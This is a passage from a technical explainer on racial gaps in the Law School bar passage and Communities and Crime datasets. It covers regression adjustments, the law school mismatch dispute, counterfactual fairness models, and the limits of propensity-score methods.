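Clydesdale estimated how far each minority group's first-year grades fell below those of white students, in standard deviations of grades within a school. He adjusted first for age and sex, then also for background, and finally also for LSAT score and college GPA. The background measures come from the entry questionnaire and include parents' education and jobs, family income, planned hours of study and paid work, children, disabilities and earlier experiences of discrimination.

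| Group, compared with white students | Adjusted for age and sex | Background added | LSAT and college GPA added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −1.128 | −1.004 | −0.635 |
| Native American | −0.970 | −0.893 | −0.656 |
| Puerto Rican | −0.930 | −0.837 | −0.622 |
| Mexican American | −0.805 | −0.702 | −0.505 |
| Other Latino | −0.548 | −0.483 | −0.332 |
| Asian American | −0.518 | −0.463 | −0.404 |

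For black students, background accounts for about a ninth of the gap and academic scores for another third, leaving more than half unexplained. The split between background and scores depends partly on the order in which Clydesdale added them, since a poorer background can also lower a student's LSAT score. For the smaller sample of students who answered later questionnaires, he also adjusted for illness and family events during the first year, the quality of teaching, and discrimination at law school. These adjustments reduced the remaining gap for black students only from 0.609 to 0.567.

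The gaps between Asian American and white students are particularly hard to explain by credentials. Asian American examinees averaged only 1.4 points lower than white examinees on the LSAT and had nearly the same college GPA, yet most of the gap in first-year grades remains after adjusting for these credentials.

Clydesdale concludes that something in the way law schools work lowers the grades of minority students, and he suggests that the cause is stigma. The data contain no measure of stigma, so he infers it from the gap that remains after adjustment, which other unmeasured causes could also produce. Students who reported racial discrimination at law school had lower first-year grades, but Clydesdale concedes that poor grades may also lead some students to conclude that they have faced discrimination.

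Bar results follow law school grades closely. Adjusting only for age and sex, Clydesdale estimates that a white examinee has a 97 percent chance of eventually passing and a black examinee an 83 percent chance. This gap is 0.939 on the scale of his probit model, a type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Adjusting also for background, LSAT, college GPA and type of law school reduces it to 0.329, roughly the difference between a 97 and a 94 percent chance. Adding final law school grades reduces it further, to 0.056, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

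Wightman found that race still had a small association with passing on the first attempt after accounting for LSAT score and law school grades, though Clydesdale could not detect one with passing eventually. The odds of passing first time were 0.76 times as high for black examinees as for white examinees with the same scores and grades. For someone who would otherwise have a 90 percent chance of passing, that means a chance of about 87 percent. The odds ratios for Asian American and Hispanic examinees were lower still, at 0.67 and 0.65, while Mexican American examinees did not differ significantly from white ones. Also accounting for the law school's cluster did not remove the differences between ethnic groups.

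Wightman's counts also allow a rough estimate, without regression, of how much LSAT scores contribute to the gap in bar passage. About 59 percent of white examinees had LSAT scores at or above the mean for the entering class, compared with 12 percent of black examinees. If 59 percent of black examinees had scored at or above the mean, and black examinees' pass rates above and below it had stayed the same, 87 percent of them would eventually have passed instead of 78 percent. The gap with white examinees would then have been 9 percentage points instead of 19. The LSAT's contribution is probably larger than this estimate, because black examinees below the mean probably had lower scores than white examinees below it.

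These estimates cover only people who finished law school and took a bar exam. Of those who started law school, 83 percent of white students and 57 percent of black students eventually passed the bar, according to Clydesdale.

### How admissions and grading shape the gap

First-year grades compare students only with their classmates, so the same LSAT score predicts different grades at different schools. A score of 36 is well below the typical median in the most selective cluster of schools (42) but well above the typical median in the cluster with the lowest scores (29).

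Classmates of different races also tend to have different scores, because schools that want a diverse class admit some minority students with lower scores. *Mismatch and Bar Passage* (Sander and Steinbuch, 2020) illustrates how large these preferences can be, using an index from 0 to 1,000 that gives up to 600 points for the LSAT and up to 400 for college GPA. At the University of Virginia's law school in 2006 and 2007, 72 percent of enrolled black students had an index below 760, while 97 percent of white students were above 800. These classes entered about 15 years after the students in the bar passage study.

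An invented example shows what such preferences do to grades. Six students belong to group A and two to group B. Each student's mark in the law exams exactly equals his or her LSAT score, whatever the student's group or school, so there is no bias in the marking and no student learns less at one school than at another. School 1, the more selective, and School 2 have four places each. A student's grade is the mark minus the average mark at the school. (The real grades are also divided by the spread of marks, but that does not affect the argument.)

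| Student | LSAT score and exam mark | Grade if schools admit by score alone | Grade if School 1 prefers one B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | +3 (School 1) | +4 (School 1) |
| A | 40 | +1 (School 1) | +2 (School 1) |
| A | 38 | −1 (School 1) | 0 (School 1) |
| A | 36 | −3 (School 1) | +6 (School 2) |
| A | 32 | +3 (School 2) | +2 (School 2) |
| B | 32 | +3 (School 2) | −6 (School 1) |
| A | 28 | −1 (School 2) | −2 (School 2) |
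| B | 24 | −5 (School 2) | −6 (School 2) |
| **Average gap between A and B** | **8** | **1.3** | **8** |

The preference swaps the B student who scored 32 with the A student who scored 36. This raises the gap in grades from 1.3 to 8, although everyone knows as much law as before. When schools admit by score alone, both B students attend School 2, where the average is low, so grading them against their classmates hides most of their disadvantage. With the preference, each school has three A students and one B student, so the gap in grades equals the full gap of 8 in exam marks.

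The preference also creates a grade gap between students with equal LSAT scores. The A student who scored 32 has a grade of +2 at School 2, and the B student who scored 32 has a grade of −6 at School 1. A researcher who compared them would find an 8-point penalty for belonging to group B, even though the two students differ only in their classmates.

Some of the gap that remains in Clydesdale's regressions could arise in this way. He checked for a related problem by repeating his analysis within each of Wightman's six clusters and got nearly identical results, which makes the gap less likely to be entirely an artefact. However, the two largest clusters contain more than 50 schools each, and an admissions preference can still move a student to a more selective school within a cluster.

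Wightman's correction, which adds each school's average predicted grade to its students' grades, addresses the same problem. In the invented example, adding back the school average would restore the gap of 8 under either admission rule. In the real data, her correction only raises the gap in final grades between black and white examinees from 1.14 to 1.20 standard deviations. Black examinees must therefore have come from schools with only slightly lower predicted averages than white examinees' schools. Preferences took some black students to more selective schools, but about 18 percent of black examinees came from the cluster with the lowest scores, compared with 2 percent of white examinees. The real grades are therefore closer to the last column of the table than to the one before it. Wightman suspects that her correction may be too small, in which case the true gap in knowledge could be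 somewhat larger.

Comparing students at a single school would remove differences in their classmates, but admissions could still distort the comparison. A school that admits a white applicant with a low LSAT score usually has some other reason, such as outstanding recommendations. If the qualities behind those recommendations also raise law grades, white students will do better than black classmates with the same score who were admitted through a preference. The records don't measure these qualities, so their effect would appear in a regression as an effect of race.

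### The mismatch dispute

In the invented example, the preference lowers a student's rank but not what the student learns. Richard Sander, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *A Systemic Analysis of Affirmative Action in American Law Schools* (2004) that preferences also reduce learning. Professors tend to teach to the middle of the class. A student with much weaker credentials will follow less of the teaching and fall further behind as the material builds up. Sander argued that this effect, which he called mismatch, leaves the student knowing less law than he or she would have learned at a less selective school.

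Grades relative to classmates can't test the theory, because they fall when a student moves to a stronger class even if the student learns just as much. The bar exam is a better test, since every candidate in a state faces the same standard.

Sander used the bar passage study to compare black and white students. According to Sander and Steinbuch's summary of his results, racial preferences in admissions accounted for the whole gap in law school grades and much of the gap in bar passage. He also simulated an end to these preferences and concluded that the number of black lawyers would probably rise. His result for grades may be compatible with Clydesdale's, although the two seem to conflict, because a gap between students with equal scores can disappear once the comparison takes account of their classmates' scores, as the example shows.

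Comparing black and white students is a weak test of mismatch. If black students do worse on the bar exam than white students with the same credentials, the reason could be that they attended more selective schools, but it could also be stigma, less money for exam preparation, or anything else that affects black students at every school. Sander's critics therefore compared similar students who had attended different schools.

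In *Does Affirmative Action Reduce the Number of Black Lawyers?* (2005), Ian Ayres and Richard Brooks used answers from the entry questionnaire to compare students who attended their first-choice school with students who had been admitted to their first choice but went elsewhere. If mismatch were harmful, the students who went to a less selective school should have done better. Ayres and Brooks found no persuasive evidence that preferences had reduced the number of black lawyers.

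Daniel Ho, in *Why Affirmative Action Does Not Cause Black Students to Fail the Bar* (2005), compared black students with similar qualifications in different tiers of law school. He found that attending a higher tier had no detectable effect on whether they passed the bar.

In *Affirmative Action in Law School Admissions* (2008), Jesse Rothstein and Albert Yoon compared students at more and less selective schools, as well as black and white students. They judged the data inconsistent with large mismatch effects but could not rule out moderate ones among students with the weakest credentials. In their simulation, ending preferences would greatly reduce the number of black lawyers, because it would keep far more black students out of law school than it would help to pass the bar.

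Sander and Steinbuch reply that the critiques have not held up. They cite Sander's 2018 replication of work by Ayres, Brooks and Ho, in which he reported errors in a leading critique and found strong support for mismatch after correcting them. They also object that the prominent critiques did not appear in peer-reviewed journals. Sander's original article did not either, as it was published in a student-edited law review.

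The economists Peter Arcidiacono and Michael Lovenheim reviewed the dispute in 2016. In the passage that Sander and Steinbuch quote, they call the evidence that black students would pass the bar more often at less selective schools "fairly convincing", especially for the first attempt. They add that the data may be too noisy for any firm conclusion.

Their doubt is well founded, because the public data do not record how far a student's credentials were from those of classmates. The LSAC standardised law school grades within each school, but not LSAT scores or college GPAs. Two students with the same LSAT score in the same cluster may have ranked very differently among their classmates, and the data don't show this. The LSAC also replaced each student's bar exam state with one of 12 regions, although some states' exams are harder to pass than others.

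Arcidiacono and Lovenheim point out that a crude measure of mismatch tends to understate any real effect. A null result from these data is therefore weak evidence against mismatch. Selective schools also choose applicants partly for strengths that the data do not record, which would further hide any harm from attending one. Wightman found that 94 percent of black examinees from the most selective cluster eventually passed the bar, compared with 66 to 83 percent in the other clusters. This does not refute mismatch, because the students in the most selective cluster had better credentials to begin with.

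Holding law school grades constant does not solve the problem, because mismatch, if it exists, reduces how much students learn and so lowers their grades. A model that compares students with equal grades therefore removes much of the effect it is supposed to measure.

Sander and Steinbuch obtained records from three law schools, which let them calculate how far each student's credentials were from the middle of the class. Students further below the middle did worse on their first bar exam, and this distance mattered more than the credentials themselves. After they adjusted for mismatch, LSAT score and college GPA, the racial gaps almost disappeared. They could measure mismatch much more directly with these records than with the bar passage study, but they list several weaknesses. One school is in a different state from the other two, one supplied only LSAT scores, and none supplied data on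 students who transferred out. Students were also not assigned to schools at random. The evidence as a whole makes it plausible that mismatch does some harm to first-time results, but it does not establish how large the harm is or that fewer preferences would produce more black lawyers.

### A causal model with hidden knowledge

Sander and his critics tried to estimate one cause of the gap. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues instead assumed a causal model of the whole process and used it to build predictions that race does not affect. Their paper made the Law School data a standard test for causal approaches to fairness.

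A prediction is counterfactually fair to a student if it would have been the same had the student's race been different. In symbols, for a student with features x who belongs to group a, and for every other group a′ and every value y,

P(Ŷ = y with race set to a | x, a) = P(Ŷ = y with race set to a′ | x, a).

If race affects LSAT scores, changing a student's race in the model also changes their score and everything else that race affects. This is different from comparing a black student and a white student with equal LSAT scores.

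Kusner and colleagues assume that race (R) and sex (S) affect a student's college GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade. A hidden variable they call knowledge (K) also affects all three. Each w is a weight that a program estimates from the data, and each b is a constant:

- K ~ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ~ Normal(b_G + w_GK·K + w_GR·R + w_GS·S, σ_G)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + w_LK·K + w_LR·R + w_LS·S))
- First-year grade ~ Normal(w_FK·K + w_FR·R + w_FS·S, 1)

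The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". The normal distribution is the bell curve, and the Poisson distribution is often used for whole numbers. In the model, knowledge has the same distribution for every race and sex, so any average difference in scores between racial groups comes from the effect of race on the scores.

Kusner and colleagues also use a simpler version without K. In this version, each score is the sum of a part that depends on race and sex and a part that does not, called the error term. The simpler version makes it easy to follow the three steps for calculating a counterfactual. Take a black student with an LSAT score of 33, use Wightman's group averages, and ignore sex:

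1. **Abduction** infers the student's hidden characteristics from the record. The average for black examinees is 29.4, so the student's error term is 33 − 29.4 = +3.6.
2. **Action** changes the student's race to white in the equations and leaves the error term alone.
3. **Prediction** recalculates the score. The average for white examinees is 37.5, so the student would have scored 37.5 + 3.6 = 41.1.

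A predictor that uses only the error term, +3.6, makes the same prediction before and after the change of race, so it is counterfactually fair if the model is right. It also makes the same prediction for a black student with a score of 33 and a white student with a score of 41.1. If the error terms have the same distribution in every group, its predictions also satisfy demographic parity.

In the version with K, two scores can't determine a student's knowledge exactly, so abduction gives a range of plausible values, which the predictor then uses.

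Kusner and colleagues trained four models on 80 percent of 21,790 students and tested them on the rest. They report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE.

| Model | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, college GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, college GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Error terms of LSAT and college GPA | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

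By a rough estimate, the two fair models explain about half as much of the variance in grades as the full model. Kusner and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, and the RMSE of Fair K is only 6 percent higher than that of the full model, but even the full model predicts grades poorly. They don't report the error of a model that predicts the average for everyone, so the estimate relies on Clydesdale's regression with race, background and academic scores, which explained 18.5 percent of the variance in first-year grades. If the full model explains the same share, the unaware model explains about 15 percent, Fair Add about 10 percent and Fair K about 8 percent.

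Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the full and unaware models are counterfactually fair. They generated records from the causal model with K, once with each student's real race and once with a different race, and compared the predicted grades. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions, and shifted the unaware model's by less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex has almost no effect on the two scores in the fitted equations. The test assumes the causal model is correct and can't check it, so the results show which predictors are fair only if that assumption holds.

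### What if the causal model is wrong?

Kusner and colleagues say that their equations are conjectures. Infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data equally well, and even an experiment on every variable could not show which set is correct.

The history of the Law School data gives two reasons to doubt Kusner's model. First, the model leaves out which law school a student attends, although first-year grades only have meaning relative to classmates. If we applied its equations to the eight invented students after School 1 introduced its preference, they would show an effect of group membership on grades that comes entirely from how the students are divided between schools. Second, the model assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every group. Even if that holds in the general population, it is doubtful among enrolled students, because admissions officers consider both race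 and academic promise when they choose applicants.

The arrow from race to LSAT score also means that the whole gap in scores counts as an effect of race, so a counterfactually fair prediction must not reflect any of it. If part of the gap instead comes from something that is correlated with race but not caused by it, a counterfactually fair predictor could use that part.

Some critics object to imagining a person with a different race. Kusner and colleagues answer that race in the model is shorthand for many specific events, some of which experimenters can manipulate, as when they vary the names on job applications. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead keeps race fixed and considers what else about a student would have to be different for the outcome to change. On the Law School data, this approach and Kusner's definition can favour different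 models.

The equations may also leave out something that affects both a student's college GPA and LSAT score, such as expensive schooling. Kusner and colleagues allow the error terms for the two to be correlated in their simpler model, but do not measure the consequences. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus and colleagues assumed different strengths of this correlation and measured how much predictions then changed with race. The full and unaware models were less fair than the counterfactually fair model at every strength they tried.

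This is reassuring about one kind of mistake. However, *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding* (2023) points out that Kilbertus and colleagues allow hidden causes only between the covariates, here the two scores, and do not consider hidden factors that link race itself to the scores or the grade. Admissions could easily create such a link, because students admitted with the help of a preference may differ from their classmates in ways that the file does not record.

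### Counterfactuals without a causal model

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) object in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* that nobody knows the true causal equations in practice. They propose to find a student's counterfactual by matching the two groups' distributions instead. Their method pairs members of one group with members of the other to minimize the average squared distance within pairs. The same pairing defines the W2 distance, but here it is extended to several features at once.

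With one feature, optimal transport pairs people who have the same rank within their own groups. The black student who scored 33 is 0.62 standard deviations above the average for black examinees, whose scores have a standard deviation of 5.8. White examinees' scores have a standard deviation of 4.9, so if both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the student's counterpart has a score of about 40.5. Kusner's simpler model gives 41.1 because it preserves the student's lead over the group average in points, not the student's rank. The two answers would agree if both groups' scores had the same spread. De Lara and colleagues prove more generally that for some causal models, including common linear ones with additive errors, optimal transport produces the same counterfactuals as the causal equations.

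This method makes counterfactual fairness much easier to apply, but it doesn't show why the groups differ. It moves the whole distribution of black students' scores onto that of white students, whether the gap came from unequal schooling or from how law schools selected their students. When there are several features, the way the method pairs students can also depend on the features' units, because one LSAT point counts as much as a full point of college GPA unless the researcher rescales them.

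*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) combines transport with a causal diagram. It assumes that college GPA influences the LSAT, so it calculates the counterfactual GPA first and then an LSAT score consistent with it. The paper uses the method to check models that predict whether a student's first-year grade is above the median. Three ways of calculating counterfactuals for black students gave similar results overall, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters little for these few variables. However, all three use the same enrolled students, so they would share any bias from admissions.

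A fair prediction may also change the outcome it predicts. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) extends Kusner's model by letting students adjust their knowledge in response to their predicted grade, perhaps by studying harder after a poor prediction. It then examines whether their resulting grades would depend on race. The Law School data can't confirm that students respond this way, because no student in the bar passage study received such a prediction.

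The most recent of these papers, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), uses Kusner's method to infer a hidden ability for each black and white student. It then uses optimal transport to remove racial differences in the predictions for students of similar ability. On the Law School data, this cut the remaining unfairness among such students to 0.009, compared with 0.088 for the earlier WFR method. The two methods had almost the same RMSE, at 1.054 and 1.052, while Fair K's was 1.086. Since first-year grades have a standard deviation of about 1, these errors suggest that none of the three methods predicts better than giving every student the average, unless the authors scaled the grades differently. The authors warn that their guarantee depends on the causal model. If the inferred ability is still related to race, predictions can remain biased even when the measured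 unfairness is close to zero.

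## Why is violent crime tied to the racial make-up of communities in these data?

Across the 1,994 communities, the black share of residents has a correlation of 0.63 with the violent crime rate. A few features describing family structure correlate with crime even more strongly, and features describing poverty, unemployment and housing correlate almost as strongly. Many of these features also differ between communities with more and fewer black residents, so they could account for some or all of the association between race and crime. How much they seem to account for depends on which features a researcher adjusts for and whether the data contain comparable communities.

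### The features that carry the association

The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists each column's correlation with the violent crime rate. A negative correlation means that crime tends to be lower where the column's value is higher.

| Feature of the community | Correlation with violent crime |
|---|---|
| Children born to parents who never married | 0.74 |
| Children living with two parents | −0.74 |
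| White share of residents | −0.68 |
| Black share of residents | 0.63 |
| Households with investment or rental income | −0.58 |
| Households on public assistance | 0.57 |
| Divorced residents | 0.55 |
| Residents in owner-occupied homes | −0.53 |
| Residents below the poverty line | 0.52 |
| Unemployment | 0.50 |
| Homes without a telephone | 0.49 |
| Vacant homes that are boarded up | 0.48 |
| Adults without a high school diploma | 0.48 |
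| Median household income | −0.42 |
| Hispanic share of residents | 0.29 |
| Asian share of residents | 0.04 |

A straight line based only on births to unmarried parents would account for about 55 percent of the variation in crime rates, compared with 40 percent for one based only on the black share of the population.

These figures also limit what any one feature can explain. Take a linear model that predicts crime from the black share and one other feature, with every column scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient on the black share is

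(r_bc − r_fc × r_bf) / (1 − r_bf²),

where r_bc is the correlation between the black share and crime, r_fc is the correlation between the other feature and crime, and r_bf is the correlation between the black share and the other feature. The coefficient is zero when r_bf equals r_bc divided by r_fc. For births to unmarried parents, that is 0.63/0.74 = 0.85. If the black share and births to unmarried parents had a correlation of 0.85, the births column alone would account for the whole linear association between race and crime.

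For poverty, the required correlation is 0.63/0.52 = 1.21, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The poverty rate alone therefore can't account for the whole association in a linear model, and neither can unemployment or any single housing column. Apart from the white share, only five columns correlate strongly enough with crime that they could account for it alone, and all five describe family structure. Several weaker features together could still account for the association.

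The family columns may track crime closely because they reflect many kinds of disadvantage. Long unemployment or the imprisonment of a parent, for example, can break up a household. The columns can therefore be strong predictors of crime even if family structure does not cause it.

The repository does not list the correlations between these features and the black share, but other work shows that the two are closely tied. *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) ranks the dataset's 124 features by how much information each gives about a community's racial group, and again by how much each gives about crime. The top halves of the two rankings share 48 features, compared with about 31 if the rankings were unrelated. Many of the 48 overlap heavily, since the table has several columns on divorce and several on two-parent families,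 so they are not 48 separate explanations.

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) report in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* that the average unemployment rates in their two racial groups of communities differ by 0.68 standard deviations. If the rates are roughly bell-shaped, a random community from the group with higher unemployment would have a higher rate than one from the other group about 68 percent of the time.

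### What the Bayesian network can and cannot show

Le Quy and colleagues used a Bayesian network to look for the features that link race to crime. They kept 21 columns whose correlation with the high-crime label passed a threshold of 0.25, then searched for the network that made the data most likely, with a penalty for complexity. In the resulting network, births to unmarried parents and children living with two parents are both linked directly to race and to the crime label, which fits their high correlations.

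Le Quy and colleagues built the network from a coarse version of the data. They turned each column into a yes-or-no feature by cutting it at 0.5, which they call the median. That value is the middle of the rescaled range, but it is far from the median of many columns. The median for births to unmarried parents is 0.17, so the cut puts far more than half of the communities on the low side. The column for homeless people counted on the street has a mean of 0.02, so the cut separates a few big cities from everywhere else.

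To illustrate the link between race and family structure, Le Quy and colleagues report that the black group makes up 92.4 percent of the communities where fewer than half of children live with two parents, and 55.6 percent of the communities where more than half do. These percentages can't both be right, because the black group makes up 52.1 percent of all communities, and an overall percentage has to lie between the percentages for its two parts. If the 92.4 percent is correct, the other figure must be below 52.1. The description of the communities is also off, because 0.5 on the rescaled column means a little over half a standard deviation below the average community, not half of the children.

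Even a perfectly computed network would leave the causes open. Suppose racial make-up (R) gives no further information about crime (C) once family structure (F) is known. Three different causal stories predict exactly this pattern:

- R → F → C: racial make-up affects family structure, perhaps because employers avoid black areas, and family structure affects crime.
- R ← F → C: family structure affects both crime and who lives in the community.
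- R ← F ← C: crime breaks up families, which changes who lives in the community.

No amount of data on these three columns can distinguish between the stories. The first implies that the probability of any combination of values is P(R) × P(F given R) × P(C given F), and the second implies that it is P(F) × P(R given F) × P(C given F). These are equal because P(R) × P(F given R) and P(F) × P(R given F) are both the probability of those values of R and F occurring together. The same argument applies to the third story.

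In the first story, family structure is a mediator, and adjusting for it hides an effect of racial make-up. In the second, it is a common cause, and a researcher who doesn't adjust for it will see an effect that does not exist. Le Quy and colleagues excluded the third story in advance by requiring the crime label to come at the end of every chain. The dates give this some support, since the census figures are from 1990 and the crimes from 1995. However, a town that was violent in 1995 had probably been violent for years, and some families may have left because of it before 1990.

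Researchers have found the same problem in Adult, the census extract on income. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) applied three well-known programs for learning causal diagrams and found that they often leave the direction of some arrows undecided, so several diagrams fit equally well. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) compared three procedures on the same Adult features and found that a path from a protected attribute to income could be present with one procedure and absent or unresolved with another. They argue that an auditor should report such disagreement as a finding, because it shows how little one can conclude from the data. A learned diagram also omits causes that nobody recorded, such as how segregated a town's neighbourhoods are or how banks have treated them.

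### Splitting the gap with propensity scores

A researcher who is willing to assume which features come first can estimate how much of a gap they explain. The simplest approach compares communities that are alike on those features, but exact matches run out quickly when there are many features. The propensity score reduces them to a single number. It is the estimated probability that a case belongs to the protected group given its other features:

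e(x) = P(protected group | features x).

Researchers usually estimate the score with logistic regression. In a large sample, cases with the same true score have the same mix of features in both groups, so comparing them removes the influence of every feature in the score. It removes the influence of omitted features only to the extent that they vary with the included ones.

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), in *Controlling Attribute Effect in Linear Regression*, used propensity scores to separate the part of a bias that other features justify from the rest. Their aim was to train linear regressions that limit only the unjustified part. According to *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015), they sorted cases into strata by propensity score and measured the difference between groups within each stratum, but did not combine the results into one figure. The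 survey points out that they could have done so with a formula from Kamiran and colleagues:

explained difference = sum over strata of (expected rate in the stratum) × (share of the protected group in it − share of the other group in it).

The unexplained difference is the total difference minus this.

An invented example with 200 towns and one feature, poverty, shows how the formula works. The percentages are the share of towns with high crime.

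| Stratum | Protected group | Comparison group | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High poverty | 80 towns, 50% | 20 towns, 40% | 0.8 |
| Low poverty | 20 towns, 20% | 80 towns, 10% | 0.2 |
| All towns | 100 towns, 44% | 100 towns, 16% | |

The total gap is 44 − 16 = 28 percentage points. The expected rate in each stratum is the average of the two groups' rates, which is 45 percent for high-poverty towns and 15 percent for low-poverty towns. The explained part is 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.15 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.18. Poverty explains 18 of the 28 points, leaving 10 unexplained.

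Weighting gives the same answer without strata. Each protected town counts 1/e times and each comparison town 1/(1 − e) times, so towns that are unusual for their group count more. The 80 poor protected towns get a weight of 1.25 and the 20 poor comparison towns get 5, so each set counts as 100. The low-poverty towns balance in the same way. The weighted high-crime rates are 35 percent and 25 percent, again a gap of 10 points.

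Another version leaves the protected group unweighted and gives each comparison case a weight of e/(1 − e), so that the comparison group matches the protected group's mix of features. Ridgeway (2005) describes this method for comparing black drivers with other drivers. In the example, the 20 poor comparison towns count as 80 and the 80 others count as 20. This raises the comparison group's high-crime rate from 16 to 34 percent, 10 points below the protected group's 44. The two kinds of weighting give the same gap here only because it is 10 points in both strata. Where the gap varies between strata, the two methods average it over different mixes of features and can give different results.

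### Estimates for the real communities

Makhlouf and colleagues applied these methods to the Communities and Crime data. They labelled a community high-crime if its rate was above the median, and compared the raw difference between racial groups with seven causal estimates. Four estimate the average effect of race after adjusting for age and unemployment. They use weighting, propensity-score matching, stratification, and a "doubly robust" method that combines weighting with a regression and is valid if either is correct. The other three use a series of regressions to estimate a total effect and split it into an indirect effect through the poverty and divorce rates and the remaining direct effect.

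The raw difference was larger than all seven estimates, and Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that it overstates discrimination. But the seven estimates are not independent evidence for this. The direct and indirect effects add up to roughly the total effect, so if they point the same way, each must be smaller than the total. The other estimates adjust for the same two features, so they would all miss the same omitted causes. Weighting worked well for the features it used, reducing the difference in unemployment between the groups from 0.68 standard deviations to 0.078. But the adjustment left out two-parent families and births to unmarried parents, the features most closely tied to crime.

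Qureshi and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They estimated propensity scores from the 48 features that ranked high for both race and crime. For each community, they took the 15 most similar communities and compared the share with high crime in the protected group to the share outside it, first without propensity weights and then with them. The weighted differences were larger, so in their view the unweighted figures understate discrimination.

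The two results conflict less than they appear to. Makhlouf and colleagues report the raw difference between all the communities in each group, without adjusting for their circumstances. Qureshi's method compares each community with its closest neighbours, so even its unweighted difference includes a good deal of adjustment. The gap could shrink when researchers first compare similar communities and then grow somewhat when they reweight the neighbours.

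With only 15 neighbours, the weights can also change a result drastically. In an example from Qureshi and colleagues, a woman on a low income has 7 women and 8 men as neighbours, and 4 of the women and 3 of the men have low incomes. The unweighted difference is 4/7 − 3/8 = 0.20. If the five men with high incomes have a propensity score of 0.8 and the other three a score of 0.5, each of the five counts four times as much as each of the three, and the difference rises to 4/7 − 3/23 = 0.44. If the five have a score of 0, they drop out and the difference becomes 4/7 − 1 = −0.43. Some of the larger weighted differences for communities may therefore be noise, especially since Qureshi and colleagues average over communities they have already classed as discriminated against or favoured. A noisier measure gives more extreme values in such a selection.

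They also trained a decision tree to describe where the weighted differences are largest. The tree splits first on the share of children aged four and under who live with two parents, so family structure is again more informative than income and housing.

Both papers call the gap that remains after adjustment "discrimination". The term suits hiring or lending records, where someone decided each outcome, but nobody decides a town's violent crime rate. An unexplained gap between communities may come from discrimination by employers, landlords or police, or from any other cause the adjustment left out.

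### Communities without counterparts

All of these methods need overlap, meaning that both groups have some members with every combination of features. Where one group has almost none, the estimate depends on a few unusual cases or on a model's extrapolation.

In the invented example, the sign of the adjusted gap can depend on a single town. Suppose the comparison group has 1 high-poverty town instead of 20, and the other rates stay the same. The propensity score for high-poverty towns becomes 80/81, so that one comparison town has a weight of 81. The adjusted gap is 26 points if the town has low crime and minus 14 if it has high crime. A negative gap would suggest that the protected group has less crime than the comparison group after adjusting for poverty.

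The real data look much like this. If Le Quy and colleagues' figure of 92.4 percent is right, only about one in 13 of the communities with few two-parent families falls outside the black group. The comparison group has even fewer high-crime communities, just 7 at the survey's cut-off. Ridgeway warns that regression is meant to adjust for small differences between groups. When the differences are large, a regression still produces an estimate, but only by extending a straight line into a region with no data.

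Adjusting for more features makes the comparison fairer but leaves less overlap between the groups. Qureshi and colleagues advise against using too many, because the model may then assign scores of exactly 0 or 1. Their 48 yes-or-no features allow about 281 trillion combinations, but the data cover only 1,994 communities. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) found the same trade-off on other datasets, including Adult. Measured discrimination fell as the number of explanatory features rose, but the strata became so small that the scores could jump to large values. Low measured discrimination after adjusting for many features may therefore mean either that the features explain the gap or that few real comparisons remain.

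Data on individual decisions can have much better overlap between racial groups. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) examined prosecutors' decisions to charge suspects and found few propensity scores near 0 or 1, so it could use the whole dataset. A suspect's race is evidently harder to predict from a case file than a town's racial make-up is from 48 census figures.

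Researchers can drop the cases with extreme scores, which Makhlouf and colleagues call trimming. This makes the estimate more stable but limits it to communities that have counterparts in the other group. The poorest communities with many black residents would be among the first dropped, and their crime rates are a large part of what the adjustment was supposed to explain.

### When poverty is part of the effect

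In the invented example, poverty explains 18 of the 28 points, and the calculation is the same whatever made the protected towns poor. If they are poor for reasons unrelated to race, it makes sense to set those 18 points aside. But if banks refused to lend there because black people lived there, and the towns became poor as a result, the 18 points are part of the harm.

To run their methods, Makhlouf and colleagues had to choose how to treat unemployment and poverty. They treat unemployment as a covariate, a feature to adjust for, and poverty as a mediator, a feature through which race affects crime. This difference is hard to defend, because an employer who avoids a black neighbourhood raises its unemployment first and its poverty afterwards. If unemployment is also a mediator, the four adjusted estimates leave out part of the effect they are meant to measure, and the raw difference may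 overstate the effect of race by less than Makhlouf and colleagues conclude.

*LaMe* (Poux-Médard, Kamary and colleagues, 2026) condenses many possible mediators into a few hidden variables instead of choosing among them. On the crime data, it treats traits of the population as the exposure and features of the city as possible mediators. In its linear model, the indirect effect through a hidden variable is the exposure's effect on that variable multiplied by the variable's effect on crime. The direct effect is the part that doesn't pass through any of them. These effects can be read as causal only if no unrecorded factor affects both the population's traits and the crime rate, or both the mediators and the crime rate. Poux-Médard and colleagues say that their applications are not meant as substantive causal analyses.

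In the 1990s, the sociologists Robert Sampson and William Julius Wilson argued that the same conditions lead to violence in black and white neighbourhoods, and that segregation concentrates those conditions where black people live. They observed that black and white residents did not live with the same levels of poverty and family disruption in any American city of more than 100,000 people. On this view, segregation causes the lack of overlap in the data. Adjusting for poverty and family structure would then remove most of segregation's effect, while relying on the very few places where segregation had not caused the usual harm.

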